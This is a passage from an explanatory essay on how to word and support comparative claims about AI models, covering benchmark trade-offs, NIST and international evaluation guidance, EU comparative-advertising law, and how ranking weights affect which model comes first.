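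When the dimensions really conflict, the report should give the exchange rate at which the two models are equal. For the capabilities of A and B, that rate is 2 points on the coding test per hour of time horizon. A is ahead if an hour is worth less than that, and B is ahead if it is worth more. If A's lead on the coding test could be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.3 points, the break-even rate could be from about 0.3 to 3.7 points per hour, even before allowing for errors in the time horizons. A buyer who values an hour at 10 points can therefore choose B confidently, but one who values it at 1.5 points has only weak grounds for choosing A.

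Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim: descriptive claims about what happened in a test, inferential claims about a wider population, and evaluative claims about which option is better. Each kind requires more evidence than the one before, as the coding result illustrates.

| Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "A solved more of these problems than B" | Correct scoring |
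| "A would solve more problems like these than B" | An interval that excludes zero, and problems typical of their kind |
| "A is better at coding than B" | Evidence that the test measures coding ability, including on larger projects |
| "A is more capable than B" | A rule for weighing coding against everything else that counts |

Words for amounts need support from the scale as well. "Graded higher" suits an ordinal grade, for example, while "twice as safe" does not.

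### What official guidance requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued two documents on these questions early in 2026. NIST announced a draft of the first, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January and invited comments until March 31. Its voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends documenting the construct being measured, keeping tests comparable across models, giving confidence intervals or standard errors, and qualifying claims.

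The second document, AI 800-3, is about statistics. NIST's *New Report* explains the document's distinction between benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider set of questions like them. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only some of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Their developers could then say which model did better on the test, but not which is better at that kind of question. NIST lets evaluators choose the measure, but wants them to state their choice and the assumptions behind their statistics.

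In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators that builds on NIST's draft. This network of government bodies has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *Best Practice* requires evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but not always to use the same prompts and settings. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits only one model gives misleading results for the others. Evaluators should record every change they make to a prompt, and report the effort setting and the uncertainty.

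Evaluators who adapt the prompts may put more work into the model they know best, though the records would let a reader check for that. The guidance also recommends adjusting prompts on one part of the test, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, and keeping the rest for the final score. This prevents evaluators from fitting a prompt to the scored questions, but it makes the result less precise. If only 50 of the 200 coding problems were left for the final score, the margin of error would double, and A's 4-point lead over B could easily be due to chance. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that a very large test can set aside a smaller share.

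The network's guidance is most useful for producing scores that others can compare. It does not cover interpreting results or adversarial testing of safeguards, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. An evaluator could follow it exactly and still have no rule for weighing one dimension against another or deciding when to call one model "safer" than another.

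### Comparative advertising in the European Union

Advertising law regulates how a company words a comparison. Directive 2006/114/EC, which EU countries apply through their own laws, covers advertising that identifies a competitor or its products, openly or by implication. Such a comparison must not mislead, and it must objectively compare one or more "material, relevant, verifiable and representative features" of the products, which may include price. The products must also meet the same needs or have the same purpose.

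These conditions fit AI models fairly well. A coding score is material and relevant to a software firm, but may not be to a hospital. The score is representative only if the developer hasn't picked the one test out of twenty that its model won. Nobody can verify a claim that a model is "more capable" if there is no test behind it.

Customers can't check the results of private tests. In a 2006 dispute between the supermarket chains Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that an advertisement need not list every price it compares, as long as the advertiser tells people where and how they can check the details or have them checked. That case was about groceries, but by analogy, a developer might satisfy the rule by giving an independent auditor access to the test questions.

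The court has also ruled on a case similar to mismatched testing conditions. Carrefour had compared prices in its own large stores with those in a rival's smaller ones. In 2017, the court ruled that such a comparison could mislead shoppers unless the advertisement itself made the difference clear. A developer that tests its own model at maximum effort and a rival's at the default setting would have good reason to disclose the difference next to the score, not in a footnote.

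The four conditions are a good test for any comparison, even one that the directive's rules on comparing competitors don't cover. Those rules don't apply to "our most capable model yet", which compares a company's product only with its own earlier ones. They also don't cover a scientific paper or an independent leaderboard that isn't advertising anything.

### Three claims to be the best

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that Gemini 4 Carbon was "the new #1". The claim is clear once readers know it refers to version 5 of the Intelligence Index. To stand alone, it would have to include the index and version, the size of the lead with its uncertainty, and the fact that other models were ahead in coding and in knowledge work.

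OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "the most capable model series yet for professional knowledge work". This claim is much better than "most capable" alone because it names a kind of work. But "yet" could refer to OpenAI's earlier models or to everyone's, and some models in the series may not be ahead. As its headline evidence, OpenAI reported that judges rated one version's work as equal to or better than a professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. That figure compares the model with people, so a claim about rival models would also need their results on the same tasks, from the same judges and at a stated cost.

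A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.5 was, "we suspect, the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". An aligned model is, roughly, one that behaves as its developers and users intend. The phrase "we suspect" signals uncertainty, but the claim doesn't specify which behaviours count. A model might be the least likely to deceive its users and still be fairly easy to persuade to help with a crime. Since safety benchmarks often rank models differently, a claim that a model is "best-aligned" needs a list of the behaviours tested, each rival's result on every test, and, if a rival did better on any of them, the weight given to each behaviour. It would also help if an outside tester repeated the comparison, because a developer knows its own tests while training its model.

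Each of these claims could be true. The missing details would mostly fit in one more sentence and a link.

### Whether readers need one number

Many readers want to know which model is better and have no time for a page of intervals and exchange rates. This is reasonable, because a buyer has to choose one model, and someone given ten scores without a summary will probably average them anyway, with weights nobody has thought about. A fixed index also makes it harder for developers to emphasise whichever test they won.

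A ranking can meet this need if it comes with its weights and the range of weights over which the order stays the same. Artificial Analysis already does part of this with its Coding Agent Index. It averages three tests with equal weight and publishes the score on each test beside the total.

Finding the range of weights that keeps the same model in first place takes one more calculation. Suppose that model V is 6 points ahead of model W on the first of three tests, 2 points behind on the second and 1 point behind on the third. With equal weights, V leads by 1 point. If the other two tests always share the remaining weight equally, V leads whenever the first test has more than 20% of the weight. The report could then read, "V ranks first with equal weights, and with any weight above 20% on the first test." This gives hurried readers the ranking and lets those who care little about the first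 test see that W may be the better choice.

With more models, a report can give each model's rank under the chosen weights, along with its highest and lowest ranks under other reasonable weights. This range depends on which weights the testers judge reasonable. If they allow every possible weighting, a model that comes first on one test and last on the others may rank anywhere from first to last, and the range is too wide to be useful. Testers can avoid this by publishing separate ranges for a few common uses, such as fixing bugs or running long projects.

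### The claim about models A and B, rewritten

The claim "Model A is more capable and safer than Model B" fails at almost every step. "More capable" leaves out that the results on two dimensions conflict. The scores don't support "safer", because the reviewers preferred B and the attack tests used different numbers of tries.

A better version needs a few more facts. Suppose that both models had the same scaffold, token budget and single attempt on the coding test, and that B failed 2 of the 4 problems that A failed. Suppose also that both ran the same tasks for the time horizon, and that the 95% interval for B's horizon is 1.1 to 2.5 times A's. The claim could then read:

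> On the same 200 coding problems, under the same conditions, A solved 98% and B solved 94%, a 4-point lead for A (95% interval: 0.7 to 7.3). B's 50% time horizon was 5 hours and A's was 3, so B's was about 1.7 times as long (95% interval: 1.1 to 2.5). On the central estimates, A ranks higher for users who value an extra hour of time horizon at less than 2 points on the coding test, and B ranks higher for users who value it at more. Reviewers graded B's handling of harmful requests "good" and A's "fair". Attackers had ten tries per request against A and one against B, so their success rates do not show which model is harder to misuse.

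A shorter version for a headline could be "A solves more short coding problems, while B can take on longer tasks and, according to reviewers, handles harmful requests better." This leaves out the intervals and the attack tests, so it should link to the full version. The word "short" is an assumption that the full version should confirm. To complete the safety comparison, the testers could start by giving attackers ten tries per request against B.
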